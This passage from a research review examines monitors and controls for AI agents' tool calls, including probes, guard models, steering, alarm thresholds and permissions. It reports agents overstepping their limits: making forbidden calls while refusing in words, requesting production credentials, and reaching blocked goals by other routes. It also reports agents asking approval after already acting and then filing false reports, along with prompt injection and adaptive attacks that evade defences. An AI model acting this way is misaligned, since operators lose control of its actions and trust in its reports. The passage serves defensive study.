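### Missed calls and unfamiliar tools

The need probe may be more useful for catching calls that the agent should have made but didn't. In a replay of 760 recorded episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 343 (34.2%) of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about 258 of these, or 75%. In the main test it identified 74% of all steps that needed a tool, so it seems to work about as well when the model is going to skip the call. A reviewer would also have to handle false alarms, since the probe flags nearly a quarter of the steps that need no tool.

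Tatsat and Shater then applied the probes to BFCL without retraining them. The need probe agreed with the reference answers 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The models' error rates imply that about 88% of these steps needed a tool, so always answering "needed" would have done as well as the GPT-OSS probe and better than the Gemma one. Tatsat and Shater nevertheless take the results as evidence that the signal transfers.

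Risk ratings transferred worse, with agreement of 46.6% and 43.7%. In one BFCL trading episode, the GPT-OSS probe rated all five steps high risk, including looking up an order and checking account information, although only placing the order was high risk under the researchers' own tiers. At the appliance firm, a monitor like this would hold up harmless lookups as well as refunds.

### The case for features that people can read

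The autoencoder also makes the probes less accurate on familiar data. For comparison, Tatsat and Shater trained linear probes on the original hidden states. The table includes macro-F1, which weights each risk tier equally, so a probe can't score well by always predicting "low".

| New Nemotron steps | GPT-OSS: features | GPT-OSS: plain | Gemma: features | Gemma: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-need accuracy | 75.3% | 81.8% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
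| Risk accuracy | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 96.3% |
| Risk macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The paper's main results list lower macro-F1 scores for the feature probes (0.64 and 0.62), but its counts match the figures here. On a slightly different set of steps, the plain GPT-OSS probe detected 64 of 83 high-risk calls and raised 8 false alarms. On BFCL, the plain probes did better in three of the four comparisons.

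Tatsat and Shater accept that plain probes usually predict better, but argue that operators in high-stakes settings need more than a score. A plain probe gives only a direction in a space of thousands of numbers. With their method, an investigator can see after a failure which features raised the alarm and at which layers, and can remove a feature to check whether the alarm goes away.

This is a reasonable argument, but the features they report don't support it very well. Gemma's leading risk features concern passwords and logins, which an auditor could understand, but they might also be detecting the topic, because many high-tier tools manage accounts and passwords. One of GPT-OSS's leading risk features is labeled "motivation / overcoming challenges", and one of Gemma's leading need features is labeled "high-freq common words, punctuation". A language model wrote these labels from examples,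 and it's hard to see how an investigator would use them.

The removal test was also very small, covering only ten steps. Removing the top 10 features changed four of the GPT-OSS need probe's predictions, while removing the top 200 changed only one of Gemma's. An explanation spread over more than 200 features isn't much easier to audit than a plain probe. An operator could use the plain probe to raise alarms and the features only to investigate those alarms, which would avoid most of the loss in accuracy.

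### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can refuse a harmful request in its final message even though it has made a forbidden tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of early 2026 for this behaviour in simulated pharmaceutical, financial, legal and other settings. When the prompt told the model to check that each call was authorised, they found 219 such cases, or about 5% of the attempts to misuse it under that prompt. When the prompt instead encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs.

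Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they sound. Any call to a tool that returned sensitive data usually counted as forbidden, and the researchers scored only the last message for refusal. So a model that looked up the records and then declined to share them would count as one of these cases. This is still a concern for the operator, because the agent opened records it should not have.

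A model that avoids using tools can also appear to have good judgement. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. When the researchers counted only runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in just 11% to 24% of runs.

In one run, Claude identified a manipulation attempt in its written reasoning, then proposed to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested four production credentials. The controls blocked the calls, but an operator relying on the model to refuse would have lost the credentials. Across the benchmark, blocking forbidden calls kept private data out of replies but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those calls.

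*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside eight open-weight models. It used requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and changed only the setting. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | Conversation, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to act with tools |
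|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Part of the difference may come from scoring, because a language model judged the conversations while software checked the other replies for the harmful call. But this can hardly explain a drop from 94% to 10%, and an operator could not have used the conversation scores to tell which models were safer with tools.

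The models' hidden states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. The researchers took the average difference in hidden states between harmful and harmless requests in ordinary conversation and used that direction to rank the tool prompts, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But with tools, the harm signal had to be stronger before the models refused. Among the third of requests with the weakest harm signal, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in conversation.

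This suggests that an operator could use an internal monitor to raise an alarm at a lower level of the harm signal than the level at which the model refuses. Rodríguez and colleagues didn't build such a monitor or compare the signal with a classifier that reads only the request. That classifier might do as well, because AgentHarm requests often state their purpose openly.

### Steering away from harmful calls

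Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to reduce harmful calls by steering. They tested a company's agent with harmful requests, such as to exclude job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They count a call as unsafe if it is valid, advances the harmful request, and either changes something or has an effect outside the system. They don't count lookups, although Cartagena and Teixeira treat many of them as violations.

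For each of 35 training scenarios, in five languages, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt and how many of four sampled replies contained an unsafe call. They then found the direction in which the state changes as unsafe calls become more frequent, and steered the model in the opposite direction at one layer. Anyone with the same access to a model could also make it less safe.

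On new requests, steering reduced the share of Llama-3.1-8B's replies with an unsafe call from 69.5% to 42.8%. Ministral-3-8B's share fell from 20.6% to 14.6%. When the researchers were choosing the steering strength, Qwen3.5-9B made so few unsafe calls that they found nothing to reduce. They also adapted the Llama direction to the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, where the share fell from 48.4% to 13.0%.

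A more realistic test used SODA, a benchmark in which the calls run in simulated environments and the agent sees the results. Steering reduced Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe runs from 238 to 166 of 400, a statistically significant reduction, but the steered agent still acted harmfully in 41.5% of runs. For Ministral-3-8B, the change was not significant.

Steering did little damage to ordinary tool use. The researchers had limited its strength so that accuracy on a small set of BFCL tasks fell by no more than five percentage points. On 914 other BFCL tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points. These tasks were all in English and all required a call, so the results don't show how steering affects borderline requests or other languages.

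The number of replies judged unsafe depended heavily on which language model was the judge. For Llama-3.1-70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 429 of 800 replies unsafe before steering and 120 after. Grok 4.5 labelled 146 unsafe before and 47 after. The two judges' labels differed on 59% of the replies that contained a possible violation, and no person checked the labels. Steering reduced the number of unsafe replies by roughly 70% under both judges, so the relative reduction is more certain than the number of harmful calls that remain.

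It's also unclear whether the direction has much to do with harm. The researchers built another direction from how often the model made any tool call, harmful or not. In Llama-3.1-8B, its cosine similarity with the original was 0.995, and steering with it reduced unsafe replies by 28.1 points, slightly more than steering with the original did. Both directions came from harmful requests, where nearly any call may be a bad one, so these results don't prove that steering suppresses all calls equally. On the BFCL tasks, the number of replies with a call fell only from 911 to 903. Steering may mainly suppress calls when the model could easily have either made the call or not. For the appliance firm, these might include disputed refunds that the customer is owed.

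### A guard model that reads the text

An operator can also have a second language model check each proposed call. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, TS-Guard, to do this. It reads the user's request, the conversation so far and the proposed call, then writes a short analysis. It judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call follows from an attacker's hidden instructions, and whether the call is safe, questionable or unsafe. In training, each of the three judgements counted for a third of the reward.

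The table shows how many calls TS-Guard and GPT-4o flagged when questionable calls counted as unsafe. The false-alarm rates follow from the accuracy and recall in the paper. ASB is another benchmark of attacks on agents.

| Source of the calls | TS-Guard: unsafe calls caught | TS-Guard: safe calls flagged | GPT-4o: unsafe calls caught | GPT-4o: safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 97% | 46% | 96% | 78% |
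| ASB | 94% | 4% | 60% | 29% |
| AgentDojo | 89% | 7% | 100% | 62% |

TS-Guard did best on ASB, but some of its training data came from other parts of that benchmark. On AgentHarm, it caught a high share of the unsafe calls but also flagged nearly half of the safe ones. General moderation models were often much worse. Qwen3Guard, which screens the text of prompts and replies, caught only 8% of the unsafe calls in ASB.

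A guard's effect on an agent also depends on what happens after an alarm. Mou and colleagues compared stopping the task with giving the guard's analysis to the agent so that it could try again. They tested both on Qwen2.5-14B with ASB tasks where an attacker had altered the user's prompt. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded 95% of the time and the agent completed 19% of its legitimate tasks. Stopping at each alarm reduced the attack success rate to 6%, but it also reduced task completion to 4%. When the agent received the analysis instead, attacks succeeded 7% of the time and it completed 30% of its tasks. The explanation seems to matter, because in a related test the attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the agent received only the safety rating and 7% when it received the full analysis.

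These reductions are larger than those from steering in *PRISM*, but the agents, tasks and attacks were different, so the numbers don't show which method is better. The guard model also works with hosted agents, and it can give a reviewer a written explanation, although the explanation may not reflect how it reached its judgement. However, it requires running a second model before every call, whereas a linear probe adds almost no computation. An operator could use a probe to select suspicious calls and run the guard only on those, but any harmful call the probe missed would go ahead without the guard checking it.

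## When a probe score is good enough to act on

A probe can stop a wrongful refund only if the operator sets a threshold and decides what happens when a score passes it. Most studies of probes report how well the probes rank cases, which determines neither the threshold nor the response. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) sets out what an operator would have to show before relying on the alarms and evaluates four monitors against that standard.

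### Why a high AUROC can give a useless alarm

Suppose the appliance firm tests a probe on 100 harmless refunds and 10 wrongful ones. Eight of the harmless refunds get the highest scores, perhaps because the amounts are unusually large. The ten wrongful refunds come next, and the other 92 harmless ones score lower. Each wrongful refund outranks 92 of the 100 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.92. But if the firm can accept false alarms on at most 5% of harmless refunds, it can flag only the five highest-scoring refunds, which are all harmless, so the probe catches none of the wrongful ones.

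AUROC is calculated from pairs of one target and one harmless case, and most of those pairs involve harmless cases that no sensible threshold would flag. For an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, only the highest-scoring harmless cases matter. Gao found that AUROC and detection at low false-alarm rates can even move in opposite directions. Retraining one probe to do well at low false-alarm rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but it then caught 81% of its targets instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This example doesn't show that such retraining works reliably, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt at a stricter setting made detection much worse.

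A probe can also separate its training cases perfectly and still miss the cases that matter. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, found a direction that distinguished a fine-tuned Qwen model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. In 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action, the score never crossed its threshold.

### What a monitoring claim has to fix

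Gao argues that "this monitor works" has no definite meaning until someone specifies eight things, which together make up an "operational validity contract". The table applies them to a refund monitor.

| Field | What it fixes | Example for the appliance firm |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the score predicts | The agent is about to pay a refund that breaks the firm's policy |
| Observability | What a rival monitor without hidden states may read at the same moment | The conversation, the tool results and the proposed call |
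| Identity | Which cases are too alike to appear in both training and testing | All conversations about the same order |
| Timing | When the software reads the score | After the model writes the call and before it runs |
| Unit | What an alarm interrupts | One customer conversation |
| Comparator | The rival monitor that the probe has to beat | A text classifier trained on the same conversations |
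| Calibration | The separate cases and the rule that set the threshold | 300 harmless conversations from last month |
| Cost | What the monitor and its alarms use up | Computing time, reviewers' time and delayed refunds |

Changing any of these changes the claim. If the firm trains a probe on wrong order numbers and later calls it a fraud monitor, the probe's old test results no longer apply.

Gao then distinguishes three levels of claim. The lowest, "representation accessibility", requires only that a probe rank new cases better than chance. For "restricted predictive value", predictions that use the hidden states must also beat those of a good monitor that has the same information at the same time but doesn't use the hidden states. The highest level, "alarm-policy validity", requires a threshold that the operator fixed in advance on separate cases. On new cases, that threshold must keep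 false alarms within the allowed limit and catch enough of the harmful cases, and the test must include enough harmful cases to measure how many it catches. None of the three levels establishes that acting on the alarm does any good.

### False alarms add up

The unit matters because an agent makes many calls in one task. If a monitor raises a false alarm on a share p of harmless calls, the chance of no alarm on one call is 1 − p. If the calls are independent, the chance of no alarm on n of them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is

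1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 5%, the chance of interrupting a harmless task is 22.6% for five calls, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty, so a false-positive rate that looks tolerable per call can be too high over a whole task.

Calls in the same conversation are rarely independent. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per call, the rate for a ten-call task could be anywhere from 5%, if one feature of the conversation sets off all the alarms together, to 50%, if the alarms never coincide. The rate per call doesn't show where in that range the rate per task will fall, so the firm should set its threshold using the highest score from each harmless conversation.

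When harm is rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate per task means that most alarms are false. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, of which one is unsafe, and the monitor catches 72% of unsafe tasks, as one of Gao's monitors did at its 5% setting. The 999 harmless tasks produce about 50 false alarms a day, and the unsafe one produces 0.72 true alarms on average, so only about one alarm in 70 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, reviewers spend over four hours a day to find about five unsafe tasks a week, and the monitor misses the other two.

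The 5% here is the false-alarm budget. In Gao's test, that monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 2.4%, which would mean about 24 false alarms a day, or 34 for every real one. This is better, but a reviewer may still start approving everything.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The firm can only estimate its false-alarm rate from a sample of harmless tasks. The safest threshold it can set from that sample is the highest score, so that only scores above it raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate can still exceed 5%, but only if every task in the sample fell outside the highest-scoring 5% of all harmless tasks. For m independent tasks, the chance of that is 0.95^m. To keep this chance at or below 5%, the firm needs m ≥ log(0.05)/log(0.95) = 58.4, so at least 59 tasks.

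In general, if α is the false-alarm budget and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it without knowing, the minimum is

m ≥ log(δ)/log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a 10% budget takes 29 harmless cases, a 5% budget 59 and a 1% budget 299.

These are the smallest samples that allow any threshold at all. With so few cases, the threshold has to be the highest harmless score, which is strict and may miss many unsafe tasks. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. For the 5% budget, Gao could use the second-highest score with 100 cases and the twelfth-highest with 372. The cases also have to be independent, so ten calls from one conversation count as one case. The formula doesn't estimate how many unsafe tasks the monitor would catch, and it relies on next month's customers resembling the sample.

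### What a probe can add to the text

In a fixed model, the input determines the hidden states, so the hidden states contain no information about the outcome that isn't already in the full input. Gao writes this as I(Y; A | O) = 0, where O is the input, A the hidden states and Y the outcome. A text reader of unlimited ability could therefore predict the outcome at least as well as any probe.

A small text classifier must infer from the words alone what the agent's model has already computed with billions of parameters, and it may need far more training data than a probe to do so. A large language model can read the text well but takes much more compute to run. In Gao's tests, copying a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's hidden states for a probe to read added no measurable delay for one request and 0.067% for a batch of eight.

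*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) compares probes with text monitors on tool calls that exceed the agent's authority. Each task in its benchmark has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy or a message from the owner, which decides whether an action is allowed. Just before the agent wrote its call, the probe's AUROC for unauthorised actions was 0.941, against 0.934 for a trained text classifier and 0.944 for a language model that read the agent's reasoning. The probe was no more accurate, but it checked a call in less than a tenth of a second, while the language model took 33 seconds. Right after the agent read the deciding fact, all three monitors were close to guessing, with the probe slightly ahead at 0.580, against 0.546 for the classifier and 0.551 for the language model.

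At that earlier moment, the outcome may be only partly determined. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed AgentDojo runs up to the point where Qwen3-8B reads an attacker's hidden instruction, then let the model continue several times from there. With written reasoning turned off, differences between starting points accounted for 91% of the variance in whether the agent obeyed. With reasoning turned on, they accounted for 62%, and the rest depended on what the model wrote afterwards. A monitor that reads only the starting point can't predict that remainder from either text or hidden states, which favours a check just before the tool call runs.

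### Four monitors tested as alarms

Gao built monitors with and without access to hidden states for four tasks and set their thresholds on separate harmless cases. Monitors had to catch at least 80% of their targets at false-alarm limits of both 5% and 10%, and none did. The table shows results at the 5% limit. The AUROC and false-alarm rate are for the combined monitor, which uses hidden states along with the other information.

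| Test | What the score predicts | AUROC | Caught without hidden states | Caught with hidden states added | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | The user's message is high-stakes | 0.96 | 38% | 64% | 0.7% |
| LASR | Llama-3.2-3B will refuse the request | 0.93 | 61% | 72% | 2.4% |
| AgentDojo | The agent will carry out a hidden instruction | 0.80 | 5% | 3% | 0% |
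| ST-WebAgentBench | A web agent will fail its task | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold | none possible |

The first two results favor probes. On Models Under Pressure, hidden states raised detection by 26 percentage points over a monitor that used only word patterns, though a stronger text monitor might close the gap. The LASR result is more convincing because the comparison monitor included predictions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Hidden states still raised detection by 11 points and roughly halved the false alarms. About a fifth of the LASR test requests had also appeared in the official training data, but on the 762 that had not, hidden states still raised detection from 62% to 71%.

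AgentDojo is the closest of the four to controlling tool calls. Gao had Qwen2.5-7B attempt each case ten times and read its hidden state between receiving the attacker's text and taking its next step. In 38 cases, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction at least once. At the 5% setting, the main probe flagged such an attempt in only 2 of those 38 cases. A second probe, which averaged the hidden states over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts but caught none of the 38.

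Raising the allowed false-alarm rate to 10% increased the main probe's catches to 20 of 38 attacks, but the probe also raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases that had a harmless attempt, or 18.7%. If the test cases had resembled the ones used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the two sets probably differed, even though they came from the same benchmark. At the 5% setting, every attack that any of the main monitors caught was in the benchmark's simulated Slack workspace, so the overall detection rate could have reassured the operator of a banking agent even though it didn't apply to banking.

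On ST-WebAgentBench, where the agent works in customer-management software, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold. A 10% false-alarm budget required at least 29, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading, because the monitor could not flag harmful cases either.

Gao rated hidden states as having restricted predictive value in the first two tests and as only accessible in the other two. These results are too limited to show that probes usually fail as alarms. The AgentDojo test used one layer of one small model and one kind of attack, and it had 38 positive cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. Counting ten attempts as one case also makes the test harder, because any of the ten can cause a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher. When Gao later counted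 only the first attempt at each case, the monitor without hidden states caught 5 of 14 at the 5% setting and the combined monitor caught 2. The first two tests reused data from which Gao had already seen results. Gao also didn't measure reviewers' time or whether anyone would benefit from the alarms.

### Inputs that differ from the training data

The best evidence on how well probes work when inputs change comes from a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on other people's systems. The probes read the model's hidden states, which only Google can access. They are used to check users' input for misuse, not to check the model's tool calls, but an operator who probes tool calls would face the same kinds of change.

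The researchers trained the probes in the table mostly on short prompts and some conversations. They then tested the probes on prompts that buried an attack in a large body of code, and on known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read and judge the text.

| Monitor | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long inputs | Missed: multi-turn attacks | Missed: known jailbreaks | False alarms: long ordinary inputs |
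|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Probe the researchers selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

The first row shows how badly a probe can fail when only the length of the input changes. Averaging dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens of an attack each score 10 and everything else scores 0, the average is 5 in a 200-token prompt but about 0.001 in a 900,000-token prompt, roughly the length of the long inputs here. Taking the highest running average avoids this, but each extra token then adds another chance of a false alarm, as each extra call does in a long task. That probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

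The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It handled long inputs well without training on them. But it missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent's context grows with every tool result, so an operator who tests a probe on short conversations learns little about how it performs on long ones.

The researchers chose their thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare among real requests. On this weighted measure, the selected probe did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe handled the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the uncertain 8%, the error was lower than for either alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has since put probes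 based on this work into Gemini, which suggests that probes can be worth running in practice when they are backed by another check.

### When a warning makes the agent worse

An accurate alarm helps only if acting on it improves the agent's results. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a critic, a small language model that reads the text of an agent's steps, not its hidden states, and predicts whether the task will fail. The critic's AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. Each agent had at most 15 steps and three interventions.

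The researchers ran three agents on HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts), GAIA (varied assistant tasks) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The ranges cover both kinds of intervention, each with and without an adjustment to the critic's probabilities.

| Agent | HotPotQA: alone | HotPotQA: with critic | GAIA: alone | GAIA: with critic | ALFWorld: alone | ALFWorld: with critic |
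|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 | 18.9 | 8.9–14.5 | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 | 34.4 | 23.3–31.1 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.5 | 46.7 | 12.2–16.7 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

No version outperformed the agent alone on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 points on both. The only statistically clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, where it still failed nearly every task.

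A short calculation shows why the failure rate matters. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B had p = 89%, r = 12% and d = 56%. The intervention rescued 10.7% of all tasks and spoiled 6.2%, for a net gain of about 4.5 points. With the same r and d, it would have done harm at any failure rate below 82%.

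Better predictions would not have helped much. Even if the researchers had intervened only in tasks that would otherwise fail, the three agents would have gained just 4 to 8 points. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B completed 57% of tasks alone, 51% with the critic in one set-up, and 49% when the software interrupted it just as often but at random, so most of the damage evidently came from the interruptions themselves. All the losses with the critic were in tasks that the agent would have solved within its first two steps. Asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, the agent had the answer at once, but the critic's interventions made it search until it ran out of steps without answering.

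The researchers sensibly recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, before deploying it. Their own estimates of r and d need caution, because the totals they publish for HotPotQA and GAIA show more rescued tasks than spoiled ones for two of the agents, which doesn't fit the losses in the table. The measured success rates are better evidence than these estimates.

These results are for a warning that said only that the action might lead to failure, and they treat every unfinished task as a loss. The appliance firm would rather leave a task unfinished than refund a fraudster, so for refunds it should count the harm prevented as well as the tasks completed.

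### Blocking, asking a person or telling the agent

Agents seem to cope better when the software blocks one call and explains what is wrong with it. The system in *StateMirror* (2026) blocks coding agents' calls that contain invented details. After its warning, the agent produced a replacement call in 78 of 79 cases, though a replacement isn't necessarily correct. The system in *AgentLTL* (2026) blocks calls that break written rules of procedure. Agents rarely insisted on a blocked call, and the highest rate for any kind of rule was 4.08%. But the warnings led to retries, which added about 6 calls for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 10 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

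An agent that drops a call may still pursue the same goal by another route. Fayyazi and colleagues started from points where an agent was about to exceed its authority and used their probe to decide when to intervene. If the score passed the threshold, the software made the model rewrite that turn under steering. Doing this once cut violations by Gemma-4-26B-A4B from 41% to 5.5% at that step, but 70% of the prevented violations happened anyway within the next six turns. Checking every call cut violations over the whole run from 68% to 15%, but the agent then completed 94% of authorised tasks, down from 100%.

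Adding an approver recovered that work. In this version, the software steers the model at the first alarm, then holds each later flagged call until someone approves it.

| Model | Violations: without → with | Authorised tasks completed: without → with | Approval requests per authorised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 70% → 9% | 99.5% → 100% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 41% → 7% | 95.5% → 95% | 0.045 |
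| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 35% → 20% | 100% → 99.5% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% → 60% | 93% → 93.5% | 0.015 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that acting on a probe can prevent bad tool calls without stopping useful ones. GPT-OSS 20B still exceeded its authority in 60% of these runs. The approver was also a program that applied the scenario's own permission rule, so it avoided the mistakes a person might make by getting tired or misreading a request. A language model approver that could refer unclear cases to a person kept the benefit and referred 25% of the requests, but the researchers tested this only on recorded requests. A gate that used a language model to read the agent's reasoning prevented about as many violations at a single step as the probe did, so the probe's advantage is that it takes less compute.

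The harness, not the agent, has to request approval. Some agents asked for permission after they had acted, as if the action were still pending. In these cases, 70% of their final reports were false, compared with 8% for other violations. A person who receives such a request can't tell from its wording that the agent has already acted, for example by sending money.

The probe also needed new data for a new kind of threat. In AgentDojo, attackers sign their instructions in the user's name, and the original probe did not detect these attacks, presumably because the agents took the instructions as authorised. After the researchers refitted the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks, the same intervention cut successful attacks on 68 other tasks from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B and from 28.5% to 17.5% for GPT-OSS 20B. The agents still completed almost as much ordinary work.

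A third option is to show the agent its own probe readings. *PaaT*, short for "Probe as a Tool", lets an agent call a function that returns estimates of its confidence and of how likely it is to refuse. On AgentHarm, agents with this function complied with fewer harmful requests. Compliance could go up when the software inserted the same readings into the context without the agent calling the function. In small models, harmful compliance fell by more than half when the surrounding software enforced the signal.

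The appliance firm can choose a response to alarms for each tool. If an alarm is raised on a search of the help pages, the firm can send it back to the agent with a specific explanation, since a second search takes little time. If an alarm is raised on `issue_refund`, the firm should hold the payment until a person reviews it, because an agent that ignores or misunderstands the alarm could still send the money.

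## Which deployments would need an internal signal

The appliance firm can prevent many wrongful refunds without reading the model's hidden states. Its software can reject any refund larger than the order's price, allow only one refund per order, and hold anything above $200 until a person approves it. A probe is worth adding only if it can catch wrongful refunds that controls like these miss.

### What controls outside the model prevent

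External controls act on the call or the system that receives it, so they work the same way whichever model wrote the call. The table shows how the firm might use them.

| Control | Example at the firm | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can open only the current customer's account | Reading a stranger's orders | Misuse of the right account |
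| Typed arguments | The order number must exist and the amount must be a number | Malformed calls and invented orders | A valid number for the wrong order |
| Spending limits | At most $2,000 in refunds a day | One huge loss | Many small ones, up to the limit |
| Sandbox | Code that the agent writes runs on an isolated copy of the shop | Damage to the live shop | Damage through anything the two share |
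| Dry run | The software lists the refunds that a bulk command would pay | Surprises in bulk changes | A mistake that looks normal in the list |
| Undo | Refunds leave the firm's bank after 48 hours | Losses that someone notices in time | Disclosures, such as an email |
| Human approval | A person confirms refunds above $200 | Mistakes the reviewer can recognise | Mistakes the reviewer can't see |

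Instructions in the prompt restrict tool calls less reliably than enforced permissions. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), three models called tools they weren't authorised to use at rates of 48.5% to 68.5%. A prompt that listed the permitted tools and prohibited the others still failed to block up to 37% of adversarial attempts. A proxy between the model and its tools, which hid the forbidden tools and refused calls to them, reduced the rate to 0%.

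Deciding what each agent may do is harder than enforcing the decision. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), agents typically have access to every tool whether or not the task requires it, and existing work doesn't solve the problem of writing narrower policies. *Progent* (2025) uses a language model to set limits on each tool's arguments based on the user's request, and the model can revise them after a tool result. For a request about a broken blender, it might restrict `issue_refund` to order 5521. Such guards vary widely in speed. In tests for *MENTOR* (2026), a Llama 3.1 agent took 0.59 seconds per proposed call with no guard and 30.7 seconds with Progent, while a guard called AgentSpec added no measurable time.

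Permissions also have to allow the agent's ordinary work, which can itself do damage. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested six open-weight models, most of them small, on database tasks that contained traps. The permissions that database vendors recommend stopped the agents from deleting whole tables but usually let them delete rows. On four of the eight database systems where these permissions were tested, they hardly changed the loss of original rows. A third to a little over half of that loss came from deletions requested in an instruction planted in the data.

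The vendors' minimum backup procedures did better, restoring every protected row when the researchers ran scripted mistakes on four systems. But a backup can't recall a payment or an email.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested several kinds of control by the same method. They rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as offline simulations, ran five current models in them, and used software to check the final state of the files, accounts and messages for harm. They also ran about half of the simulations with defences taken from the incident report or the vendor's fix. For some of these simulations, they wrote an adaptive variant designed to get around the defence. The table pools results from the five models.

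| Defence | Runs with harm | Runs with harm, adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or warning labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Allowlists, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |

The columns cover different sets of incidents, so the drop in protection is only approximate. Many of the failures happened because the check matched the form of a call and the variant changed that form. In one case, a rule listed the web paths that the agent must not fetch. The variant put the data at an unlisted path, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three runs.

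Confirmation looks perfect here partly because the simulated user approved exactly the actions that the task called for. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses reports of agents damaging files, concludes that real users can't reliably recognise what a tool call will do to their files. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that a system can require approval for an exact shell command but can't infer from the command which files will disappear. GPT-5.6-luna also completed fewer of its tasks with confirmation (26%) than without any defence (40%).

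### Two deleted databases

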